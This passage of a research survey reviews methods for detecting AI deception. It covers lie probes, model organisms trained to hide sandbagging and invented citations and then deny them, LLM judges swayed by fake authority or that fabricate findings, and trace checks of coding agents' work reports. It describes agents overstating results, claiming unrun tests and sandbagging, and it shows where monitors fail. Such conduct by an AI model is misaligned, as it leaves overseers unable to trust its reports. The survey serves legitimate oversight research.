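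In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for some of these confident errors. They asked a model to choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question mentioned a record label that both had worked with and ruled out anyone associated with the All-Stars, which should have excluded Clapton. The model chose Clapton anyway, possibly because it associated the label more strongly with him.

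Tong and colleagues' detector removes the most influential keyword from the question and asks again. The model's support often shifts to the correct answer if its first answer was wrong, while the model tends to become undecided if it was right. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists that the model had the knowledge to answer. However, it needs two candidate answers to compare, and an auditor reading an ordinary transcript has only the one the model gave. Tong and colleagues also found that no type of detector was best on every benchmark.

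### Lies on instruction and lies from training

To identify a lie, a researcher also has to know what the model believed. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports tests by AISI that deal with this problem in two ways. First, the researchers asked 31 open models trivia questions that the models normally answered correctly, and added instructions that encouraged either honesty or lying. The models had between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

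Second, they trained 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One type invents plausible academic citations when it answers questions about AI safety. Another deliberately does badly at maths in English. All of them discuss the hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers when a user asks. The lies in this test were these denials, so the results don't show whether a detector would flag an invented citation when the model first gives it.

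The researchers compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe follows the 2025 method described above.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads its internal states at the yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours each answer.
- A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the written reasoning and the answer but not the instruction to lie.

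| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, model organisms | AUROC, model organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Judge | 0.95 | 0.82 | not given here |

These figures are medians, and the judge's 0.95 is calculated from the results for individual models. The two probes' scores drop more steeply if the organisms are compared only with the Qwen models they came from. On those two models' instructed lies, the Apollo probe scored 0.95 and 0.84, and the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 and 0.88.

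Some of the loss came from the threshold. The Apollo probe still carried some signal (AUROC 0.75), but the researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, which worked poorly for the organisms. If the false positive rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean the probe caught only about 5% of the lies. An auditor could choose a better threshold with labelled examples from the same organism, but would not have them when looking for an unknown behaviour.

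The detectors also failed for different reasons. One type of organism secretly assumes that the user is a man or a woman. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the instructions they had used to create it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were at chance on this instructed model, so they could not detect this kind of lie even when it had not been trained in. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that training the behaviour into the model weakened the probe.

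The judge scored 0.82 partly because it read the same reasoning that the researchers had used to select the transcripts. To make sure that each organism was lying, they kept only transcripts whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. The judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on instructed lies from Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which do not write out separate reasoning. The Apollo probe scored 0.74 to 0.84 on the same models. Probes may therefore be most useful when a model does not write out its reasoning.

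All four detectors did better on instructed lies when the models were more capable. This is encouraging, since auditors care most about those models, but the comparison did not include lies that models were trained to tell. No one trained the organisms to evade the detectors, either.

#### Doubts about earlier results

Cooney and colleagues also found a mistake in the evidence for the original 2025 probe. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. The published method averages the scores within each reply and sets the threshold so that 1% of replies exceed it. The released code instead set the threshold from the scores of word fragments pooled across all replies. When Cooney's team followed the published method, the detection rate on a set of role-played lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

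Many older model organisms may not have been lying either. A model trained to deny something might come to believe the denial or repeat it automatically. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Many use Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about its own behaviour are unreliable. Without any special training, it confessed to inventing citations on 8 of 40 questions, while each of the two ordinary Qwen models did so on 1. A probe that doesn't flag such an organism's denial as a lie may therefore be correct.

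*Telling FIBS* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about probes and suggests that their performance depends on the preceding conversation. It tested a probe on organisms with hidden goals, including one that invents citations and one that deliberately does badly at maths. On the maths organism, the probe scored 63% when the transcript contained only a question about the organism's goal and its denial, and 93% when the organism had answered a maths question in the previous turn. An auditor may therefore learn more by questioning a model immediately after a suspicious answer than by asking about its habits in general.

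### False alarms on harmless falsehoods

A probe that recognises deception should ignore false statements that nobody means as true. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this with two of the original 2025 probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One had learned from the paired instructions described earlier, and the other from role-played scenes in which a character had a reason to lie. Every test item was honest, so any flag was a false positive.

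| Test | What the model does | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only" and counterfactuals | Says openly untrue things as a joke or game | 87–100% |
| Recital | Speaks a scripted lie as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | Answers as a 14th-century farmer would | 4% for the paired-instruction probe, 96% for the role-play probe |
| Alien, paraphrase and translation | Describes Earth as a visitor, or rewords or translates someone else's lie | Below 36% |

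In one recital, the model plays a student who tells a teacher that late work was due to a grandmother's surgery. The system prompt says this is a rehearsal, so nobody is being deceived, but the probes flagged nearly all such lines. They flagged far fewer when the model translated or paraphrased a lie. A lie in the text is therefore not enough to trigger the probes, which may respond more strongly when the model speaks the line in character than when it handles the line as an assistant.

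The alien test is harder to interpret because the published example correctly names Russia as the largest country. If most of the alien's answers are true, a low false positive rate does not show that the probes can recognise an innocent falsehood.

Gupta and colleagues caution that their results apply to these two probes and may not hold for other designs. They averaged scores over the whole reply, but the paired-instruction probe was trained on unfinished statements, and this mismatch might have caused some of the false alarms. False alarms still matter to auditors because stored transcripts contain fiction, jokes and drafted dialogue. If a probe flags most of these, a person must sort the harmless cases from the deceptive ones.

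### Lies that nobody asked for

Most tests of lie probes use instructed lies, which are easy to produce and label, but audits mainly look for unprompted ones. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of lie on models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, measuring how often a probe scored the deceptive reply in a pair above the honest one.

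On prompted lies, this paired AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00. On unprompted lies, it was 0.61 and 0.54 in two tests of the smaller model, and 0.72 and 0.53 in two tests of the larger one. Only 271 of 2,979 deceptive responses in one set and 122 of 2,928 in the other were unprompted lies. With so few cases, 0.53 and 0.54 are indistinguishable from chance, though 0.72 is clearly better. At the threshold used, the probe flagged only 9% and 2% of the unprompted lies.

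The same study shows that a probe can be useful when its training data match the task. During training, Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes to decide which replies an expensive, reliable reviewer should check. When the probe was set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. But when the probe was trained on a different dataset, it flagged too many honest replies for the method to be practical.

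*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) may help explain why instructed lies are a poor substitute for spontaneous ones. Probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed lies almost perfectly, but probes trained on instructed lies did less well on spontaneous ones. Probes trained to sort instructed lies into types did no better than chance on spontaneous lies.

The best position in the text for detecting lies also differed between the two kinds of probe. Probes trained on instructed lies detected spontaneous lies best when they were trained on the model's state at the end of the prompt, before the answer began. Probes trained on spontaneous lies found little signal there, probably because an instruction to lie is already in the prompt, while a spontaneous lie may take shape only as the model answers. Training on spontaneous lies therefore looks better, but it requires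 finding and labeling enough of them first.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found a similar loss when they tested lie detectors on new kinds of lie. Four open models judged whether factual statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. Detectors with full access to the models' internal states had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds. In one new kind of lie, models chose a wrong answer to a question with harmful uses but gave a different answer in neutral conditions. For two of the three models tested on this kind, the detectors did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47.

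A classifier given only the words of the question and reply scored between 0.78 and 0.91 on the original kind of lie, depending on the model. It used simple word counts and was tested on new statements, so it is unlikely to have been detecting which statements were true. Much of its success probably came from how the models word their replies when told to lie, as with the deceptive agent in the RogueAI game. Access to the internal states closest to the output added 0.13 to the score on average, so the probes had information that the classifier lacked. Goyal and colleagues suggest that part of this information reflects the instruction to lie.

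Training on more data often lowered the detectors' scores on new kinds of lie while raising them on the kind they were trained on, although more data usually makes a detector more reliable. Deeper access to the model had the same effect for the wrong-answer lies. Both patterns would be expected if the detectors were learning the peculiarities of one dataset.

### Intent or content?

Natarajan and colleagues take a more favourable view of what probes learn, arguing that a probe trained on paired instructions tracks the intent to deceive, whatever the subject of the statement. They trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the word fragments used. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

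They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, forgery and bluffing, and trained a probe on each. On artificial test sets for the same 16 kinds, the matching probe ranked among the best three in 8 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance. It also beat the standard probe in 12 of the 16 cases. Probes trained on harmless behaviour, such as joking or admitting ignorance, gave a different pattern of scores from the deception probes. This suggests that a probe learns something about the kind of deception described in its instruction pairs.

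But the 2.5% figure supports a narrower conclusion than "intent, not content". The training sets differed in the subject and structure of short factual statements, so the figure shows that it hardly matters whether a probe is trained on facts about whales or history. It does not show that the probe ignores tone, role-play or format in the replies it later scores. The tests on sarcasm and recital changed those features in transcripts with no intent to deceive, and probes of the same type raised false alarms almost every time.

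The 70.6% figure is also ambiguous because an instruction to deceive may create an intention in the model, but it also changes the words in the prompt and the character the model plays. A probe that responded only to the character would depend on the instructions just as heavily. To separate these explanations, researchers would need training examples in which the model plays a dishonest character without trying to mislead anyone.

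Some of the team's own results count against the intent view. On one set of questions, where models were under pressure to deny facts they knew, the standard probe did worse than guessing (AUROC 0.374), usually giving the honest reply the higher deception score. In one example, it flagged a truthful answer about faults in the 737 MAX airliner from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

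Matching the probe to the kind of deception improved detection. On the same set of questions, a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Across ten datasets, the average AUROC was 0.689 for the standard probe, 0.721 for the best single alternative and 0.797 when the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset. They picked those probes after seeing the results, so the last figure is too high. The best probe on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. But an auditor who doesn't yet know what kind of deception to look for can't choose a probe this way.

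Probes trained directly on examples from each dataset were almost perfect, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Internal states clearly hold enough information to separate honest replies from deceptive ones when a probe is trained on the same dataset. The transfer tests cast doubt on whether that information also marks deception in other datasets.

If the intent view is right, it also limits what a probe can do in an audit. A model can invent a citation without intending to mislead, and a probe that responded only to intent would not flag it, so the auditor would still have to look the citation up.

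## Tests of language models as judges

Because a judge reads for meaning, it can catch a fabrication that contains no telltale words if something in the transcript contradicts it. If a judge finds no evidence for or against a claim, its verdict may depend on how the claim sounds.

### Setting up a judge

The instructions for the judge in *LH-Deception* show what a detailed set-up looks like. The judge is OpenAI's GPT-5, and it reviews an agent that carries out 14 business tasks for a simulated supervisor. Its prompt contains:

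- the round under review, followed by the full history of the run
- definitions of three kinds of deception: falsification, concealment and equivocation
- rules for difficult cases, such as allowing estimated figures if the agent labels them as estimates
- an instruction to flag a statement only if the agent plausibly meant to mislead
- a severity scale from 0 to 4
- a fixed format for the answer, with a verdict, a confidence score, reasons and evidence, preferably direct quotations

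The judge must answer true or false even when unsure, and it can express doubt only through the confidence score. Giving the judge the full history, rather than only the step after a disruptive event, raised the share of flagged rounds by an average of 7.1 percentage points across four models. No one checked the extra flags against human labels, so some may be false alarms.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared several ways of helping a judge, using small versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3. The judge had to pick the better of two replies to a prompt. These are the results for the version with 4 billion parameters, averaged over four kinds of task:

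| Help given to the judge | Correct choices | Computation, relative to the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (basic prompt) | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Detailed written criteria | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| A reference answer from a Claude model | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to padding. When another model had lengthened the worse reply, the judge's verdicts were consistent 73.9% of the time without reasoning and 83.5% with it.

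Written criteria beat reasoning in one category, safety, by 95.3% to 87.7%. The right verdict on safety depends on a policy that the judge can't work out by reasoning more. Deception is probably similar, since a judge has to know whether leaving out bad news, for example, counts as deception.

### Invented authority, confident tone and neat formatting

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested whether judges prefer a wrong answer that looks authoritative. They built three sets of 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the incorrect answers without changing what they claimed. In the first set, Llama added invented studies and institutions. One answer cites a made-up 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that charging a phone past 100% kills it. In the second set, Llama added phrases such as "It is an indisputable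 fact that". In the third, where the answers were maths solutions, it added headings and typeset equations.

The judge saw both answers and had to choose the correct one. The table shows how often it chose the wrong one. The last three columns show the results for invented authority after each of three remedies.

| Judge | Invented authority | Confident tone | Formatting | Authority, with a warning | Authority, with self-critique | Authority, with an outside critic |
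|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.2% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 9.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.8% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 17.2% | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.0% | 7.2% | 8.8% | 25.2% | 34.4% | 38.2% |

Invented authority reduced the judges' accuracy by far the most, and Gemma did barely better than chance. The authority and confidence tests both used questions from TruthfulQA, so harder questions probably don't explain the gap between them.

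The experiment can't show how many verdicts the new style changed, because it didn't test the judges on the original answers. Llama also made the correct answers plainer or more hesitant. In one pair, the correct answer, that a vaccine does not cause autism, ended with "not totally sure though". A judge that chose the other answer may have been influenced more by this hesitation than by the citation.

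Warning the judge about authority bias before it chose worked best against invented citations. The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors, while asking Claude to criticise its own verdict corrected 28. In a typical failure of self-critique, Claude identified the claim as false but still approved its earlier choice because that answer addressed the question more directly. Self-critique did reduce errors for all three judges on all three tests, whereas the warning slightly increased errors on the formatting test. The outside critic, a small model trained to spot other biases, made the judges worse in five of the nine combinations of judge and test.

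The gains from the warning may be misleading because the answer with the impressive citations was always wrong, so a judge could have scored 100% by distrusting citations. Real transcripts also contain accurate claims with genuine sources, and the experiment did not measure how many of those a warned judge would reject. To give such a warning, the auditor also has to know which bias to expect. When Claude was asked only to look for bias in general, self-critique lowered its errors on invented authority from 21.2% to 19.2%.

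*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) measured changed verdicts directly, although its 11 models were deciding on hiring, investment and similar matters, not auditing transcripts. Changing only someone's credentials altered 5.8% of decisions on average, barely above the study's 5% allowance for random variation, but it altered 22.6% in finance (95% interval 15.7% to 31.5%). A changed verdict shows that a judge is unstable, but the first verdict may have been the mistaken one. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) also distinguishes instability from error in its tests of judges on noisy text.

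Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, isolated tone more cleanly by comparing summaries with equivalent content and making one of them more assertive. They tested five small open models as judges:

- With a direct prompt, the share of verdicts favouring the assertive summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.
- When the prompt listed criteria such as accuracy and fluency, it rose by 8 to 14 points.
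- When the judge had to quote its evidence first and then score the summaries from those notes alone, it rose by at most 2 points.

The criteria may have backfired because an assertive summary also seems more fluent. The evidence-first judge usually called the two summaries equal, which was correct here, but a judge that often calls ties might also miss real differences. Ties can't explain its whole advantage, because the judge with listed criteria also called most pairs equal when there was no misleading cue. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Much larger judges might behave differently, but size alone does not prevent bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several.

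### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

Agents usually explain their results, and an explanation can mislead a judge even when the judge can see the evidence against it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image-reading models as judges, giving each a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer. One question asked which country on a chart ended with the second-lowest income per person. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were correct. Each judge saw every answer both alone and with explanations that GPT-5.4 mini had written to support it.

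| | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

The first row is the judges' average recall and the second is their average false positive rate. Adding persuasion techniques such as flattery and threats to a plain justification did not increase its effect.

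Judges accepted even wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" 36–39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added. Some of those reversals would have happened anyway, since judges accepted 10% of the same answers when given empty filler text instead of an explanation. Explanations taken from other questions made judges reject far more answers, both right and wrong. The judges were therefore responding to the explanation's content, not just its presence.

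Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more willing to accept. It uses two quantities, where *z(p)* is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it:

- discrimination = *z*(recall) − *z*(false positive rate)
- criterion = ½ × [*z*(recall) + *z*(false positive rate)]

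A lower criterion means that the judge accepts answers more readily. With the averages in the table, a plain justification moves the criterion from −0.46 to −0.84, while discrimination hardly changes, from 0.54 to 0.61. The judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

This shift would make an estimate of how common false answers are badly wrong. Suppose an auditor measured a judge's error rates on bare answers, then used the judge on answers with plain justifications, and 10% of those answers were wrong. With the average rates in the table, the judge would flag about 14% of the answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the error rates from bare answers, would estimate that −47% were wrong, which is impossible.

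When open models saw an explanation, their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points, while the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rose slightly. Being swayed by an explanation can be reasonable, since the judges could answer only 52% of these questions correctly themselves and had reason to learn from one. But on 70 easier questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments still lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

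Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence remedies on ten of the judges. Telling a judge to be conservative about accepting answers worked best, raising the rate at which wrong answers were rejected by 25% relative to the rate with persuasive arguments alone. Telling it to work out its own answer first raised the rate by 13%. The results depended heavily on the model. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B but lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B, so an auditor would have to test a remedy on the judge in use. The main tests used the lowest reasoning setting available for each model, which may have made the judges easier to mislead, but persuasive arguments still misled judges that were asked to reason before giving a verdict.

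### Findings that the judge made up

An auditor with thousands of transcripts may want to give a judge many at once. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro could find errors planted in academic papers. Each paper contained a misspelling such as "efficency", a reversed claim such as "deteriorations" for "improvements", and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain".

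| Test | Papers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Small batches, of 7 and 3 papers | 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Large batches, six of 8 papers each | 48 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

In the large batches, Gemini returned the table it had been asked for, with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons, but most of the errors it listed did not exist. They included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", neither of which appears in any of the papers. These inventions resemble the absurd phrases that the researchers had planted, so Gemini had probably inferred what kind of finding they wanted. It did not report any difficulty, so an auditor who read only the table would have had no reason to doubt it.

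Parekh and colleagues recommend small batches, but their results don't establish that batch size caused the collapse. The judge found 15 of the 21 errors in the "small" batch of seven papers, but no more than 2 of 24 in any "large" batch of eight. One extra paper is unlikely to make that much difference. The judge also found only 3 of the 9 errors in the batch of three papers, a lower rate than in the batch of seven.

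Gemini also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and the researchers acknowledge that failed downloads could explain the result. Pasting the same papers directly into the prompt would help settle this. The study tested only one model, on its free tier, and ran each test once. Even if failed downloads caused the result, an auditor faces the same danger, because a judge that has not read its material can still produce a convincing report on it.

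Of the three kinds of planted error, reversed claims most resemble fluent fabrications because they are grammatical and sound normal. In the single-paper and small-batch tests, Gemini found 6 of 12 reversed claims, 6 of 12 misspellings and 9 of 12 absurd phrases. These results are consistent with plausible errors being harder to notice, but with only 12 errors of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

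A simple program could have caught the invented findings by searching each paper for the words Gemini claimed to find there. The same check would work for a judge that has to quote the transcript it is reviewing. It would not recover the 140 errors Gemini missed or catch a judge that quoted a real sentence but misread it. An auditor could estimate how often a judge misses errors by planting a few known errors in every batch and counting how many the judge finds.

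### Agreement with human readers

The human checks in *LH-Deception* are more encouraging. An expert spent three hours reviewing one complete run of 16 rounds and disagreed with the judge about one. The judge correctly treated a small arithmetic slip as an honest error. It also flagged a figure that the agent had inflated tenfold and justified with a false formula. In the disputed round, the agent took a measure from a file and proposed its own target for it. The judge called this falsification because the target was not in the file, but the expert saw nothing deceptive in suggesting one.

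Sixteen rounds are too few to establish an error rate. One disagreement in 16 is about 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 30%. That range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the rounds were independent, but they all came from the same agent working on connected tasks. The count also combines missed deception with false alarms. If three of the rounds had been deceptive, a judge that never flagged anything would have disagreed with the expert only three times.

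*LH-Deception* also reports a larger check, in which three experts labelled 155 rounds from ten runs. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.732. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If both the judge and the experts considered half of the rounds deceptive, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.732 would mean they agreed on about 87% of rounds and disagreed on about 21 of the 155. This agreement is much better evidence than the single run, and it suggests that the judge applies its definitions roughly as people do.

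The judge and the experts can agree and both be wrong, because they read the same text. Suppose a set of transcripts contains 100 fabrications, of which 60 conflict with something else in the transcript and 40 are fluent fabrications with no such conflict. If the judge and the experts all catch the 60 and miss the 40, they agree perfectly, and the judge's recall measured against the experts' labels is 100%, although its true recall is 60%.

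The problem is smaller for claims about documents that the reader can see. In one run, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B cited a company file for the claim that 33% of departing customers had left for a particular reason. The file contained no such figure, which both a person and a judge could check. But if an agent says that it double-checked its calculations, neither has anything to compare the statement with. The agents in *LH-Deception* produced only text and used no tools, and the judge did not see their private reasoning. Researchers need labels from outside the text, such as an execution trace or the true state of the task, to find the errors that human and machine readers share.

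## Checks of claims against records and execution traces

An execution trace can serve as outside evidence of what an agent did. Suppose an agent finishes a coding task with the sentence "All 212 tests pass." A trace-grounded check of that sentence has four steps:

1. Extract the claim. A language model usually does this, turning the sentence into parts that a program can test: a test run took place, it covered 212 tests, none failed, and the tested code is the code the agent delivered.
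2. Find the matching event. A program searches the trace for calls to the test tool and selects the last one after the agent's final edit.
3. Compare. The program reads the passes and failures in the tool's output and sets them against the claim.
4. Return a verdict: supported, contradicted or no record.

| What the trace shows | Verdict |
|---|---|
| After the last edit, a run with 212 passes and no failures | Supported |
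| After the last edit, a run with 209 passes and 3 failures | Contradicted |
| A run with 212 passes, then another edit | No record for the delivered code |
| No test run at all | No record; if the trace is complete, the result is a fabrication |

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that applies similar steps to statements about an agent's run. Each statement must cite the part of the record it is based on, and the system rejects it if the reference is missing or of the wrong type. For example, a statement that one call came before another must cite exactly two events. The system then checks simple statements mechanically and sends those that need interpretation to a separate checker, which determines whether the source fully supports them.

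The comparison is easiest when the software summarises each tool call in a fixed form. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software signs a receipt for every call, recording the tool's name, the time and the number of results. If a model's output reports five search results and the receipt records three, the program finds the mismatch. It also catches claims that cite nonexistent receipts.

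The second step, finding the right event, is easy to get wrong. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a citation and a log can both be genuine but belong to a different claim. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases. It had run earlier versions of the program, but the delivered file differed from all of them. A checker that accepted any successful run would have passed the report.

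### Where wording still matters

A check against the execution trace can tell a true "All 212 tests pass" from a false one, which a detector that reads only the sentence cannot do. The result is the same if the agent writes "the suite is green" or adds "I believe". Plain, specific, confident claims, which keyword scanners miss, are the easiest to check against a trace. For instance, OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop when it had no tool for running code, and a list of its tools would have been enough to show that the claim was false.

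A checker can compare only the claims it extracts, so wording affects what gets checked. "Everything looks good" could refer to the tests, the build or the whole task, and if the extractor skips the sentence, the claim goes unchecked. A change of style can therefore lower a trace-grounded check's recall, although the effect should be smaller than for a scanner that depends on particular words. The extractor can also drop a hedge, which can turn a cautious forecast into a false statement of fact.

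*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a claim that is hard to extract. An agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it "should start normally". When the user tried it, it hung. The word "should" left some doubt, but the agent was still giving an assurance that a test with a stand-in could not support.

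### Reports from real coding work

Yang and colleagues took 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers in ordinary projects and compared each one with the records of the work before it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37%). A claim was unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records showed.

Most such claims had some basis in what the agent had actually done. The team collected claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, and could classify 339. In 69% of these, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after making real edits and running real tests. In 13%, it misreported something it had observed, such as a count or the result of a check. These proportions cover only errors that users noticed, so they may understate the kinds that are harder to see.

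In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted to update had not changed. A checker would have marked the figure of 225 tests as "supported". The false claim was "Done", and a checker has to know what the user asked for to test it.

The team also built FaithDetector, which breaks a report into claims and checks each against the records, guided by the categories of error they had found. They compared it with a plain prompt that asked the same model, GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims. Both had the full report and the same records.

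| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Unfaithful claims missed, of about 480 | about 63 | about 195 |
| False alarms, on about 1,870 faithful claims | about 42 | about 78 |

The counts in the last two rows follow from the published rates and the total of 2,356 claims. With the plain prompt, the model also had access to the records but still missed about two in five unfaithful claims, so access alone was evidently not enough. One of these claims was that a list had "infinite scroll", when it loaded more items only if the user pressed a button.

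FaithDetector raised some false alarms because it required too much evidence. In one case, an agent said that an installation command had created a file. The command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the agent's inference.

Even people could not resolve 56 of the 395 disputed claims the team collected, because the records did not establish the state of the work. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) handles such cases by specifying in advance what record each kind of claim needs and abstaining when that record is missing, so that missing evidence is not counted as a positive result. An auditor should count abstentions separately, because adding them to either the honest or the unfaithful claims would bias the estimated rate.

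### A rule and a judge that barely agree

Some claims can be checked fully mechanically. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) introduces a language for writing rules about traces, based on linear temporal logic, a notation for the order in which events must happen. A rule might require that every search eventually leads to a citation. A program applies the rules without a judge and always gives the same verdict on the same trace.

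Such rules can find problems even when the answer is correct. On a set of artificial arithmetic tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its tool calls. If the agent had claimed to follow the prescribed procedure, its correct answers would have been poor evidence for that claim.

One rule bears directly on fabrication. It requires every file path, identifier and number in the final answer to appear somewhere in the tools' outputs:

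for every item *e* in the answer, *e* is in the tool outputs

Elkoussy and Perez tested it on three open models that had to find where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects. For comparison, they had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge whether the trace supported every factual claim, given the question, the trace and the answer. It judged each trace five times.

Over 1,917 traces, the rule and the judge agreed 77.6% of the time. That sounds respectable, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. The reason is that both rejected most traces. The rule passed 20.9% and the judge 6.4%, so two unrelated checkers with those pass rates would agree on about three-quarters of the traces:

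- chance agreement = 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 0.754
- kappa = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.09

The same totals give *x*, the share of traces that both passed. The share that both rejected is 1 − 0.209 − 0.064 + *x*, or 0.727 + *x*. Total agreement is therefore 0.727 + 2*x*, and setting this equal to 0.776 gives *x* = 0.0245, or about 2.5% of traces.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
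|---|---|---|---|
| Rule passes | 2.5% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| Rule rejects | 3.9% | 75.2% | 79.1% |
| Total | 6.4% | 93.6% | 100% |

The totals show that about six in ten of the judge's passes went to traces that the rule had rejected. This contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient. If it were necessary, the judge would never pass a trace that the rule rejects, and the two would agree 85.5% of the time.

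The checkers can make different kinds of mistakes. A refusal contains no file paths or numbers, so it passes the rule automatically. When the researchers told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the two larger models passed more often, mainly because they refused more often. The rule might also reject a well-supported answer that writes a file path in a different form from the tool's. Without human labels for the disputed traces, nobody can say which checker was right more often.

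Passing the rule also had little to do with being correct. About 85% of the passes came from the smallest model, whose passing answers were mostly wrong. Fewer than 2% of all traces had an answer that was correct and passed. The largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered about half the questions correctly under the ordinary prompt, but none of its answers passed. It was probably recalling well-known code from its training. A correct answer recalled this way is misleading only if the model also claims or implies that it looked the answer up.

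### Splitting the verdict into small questions

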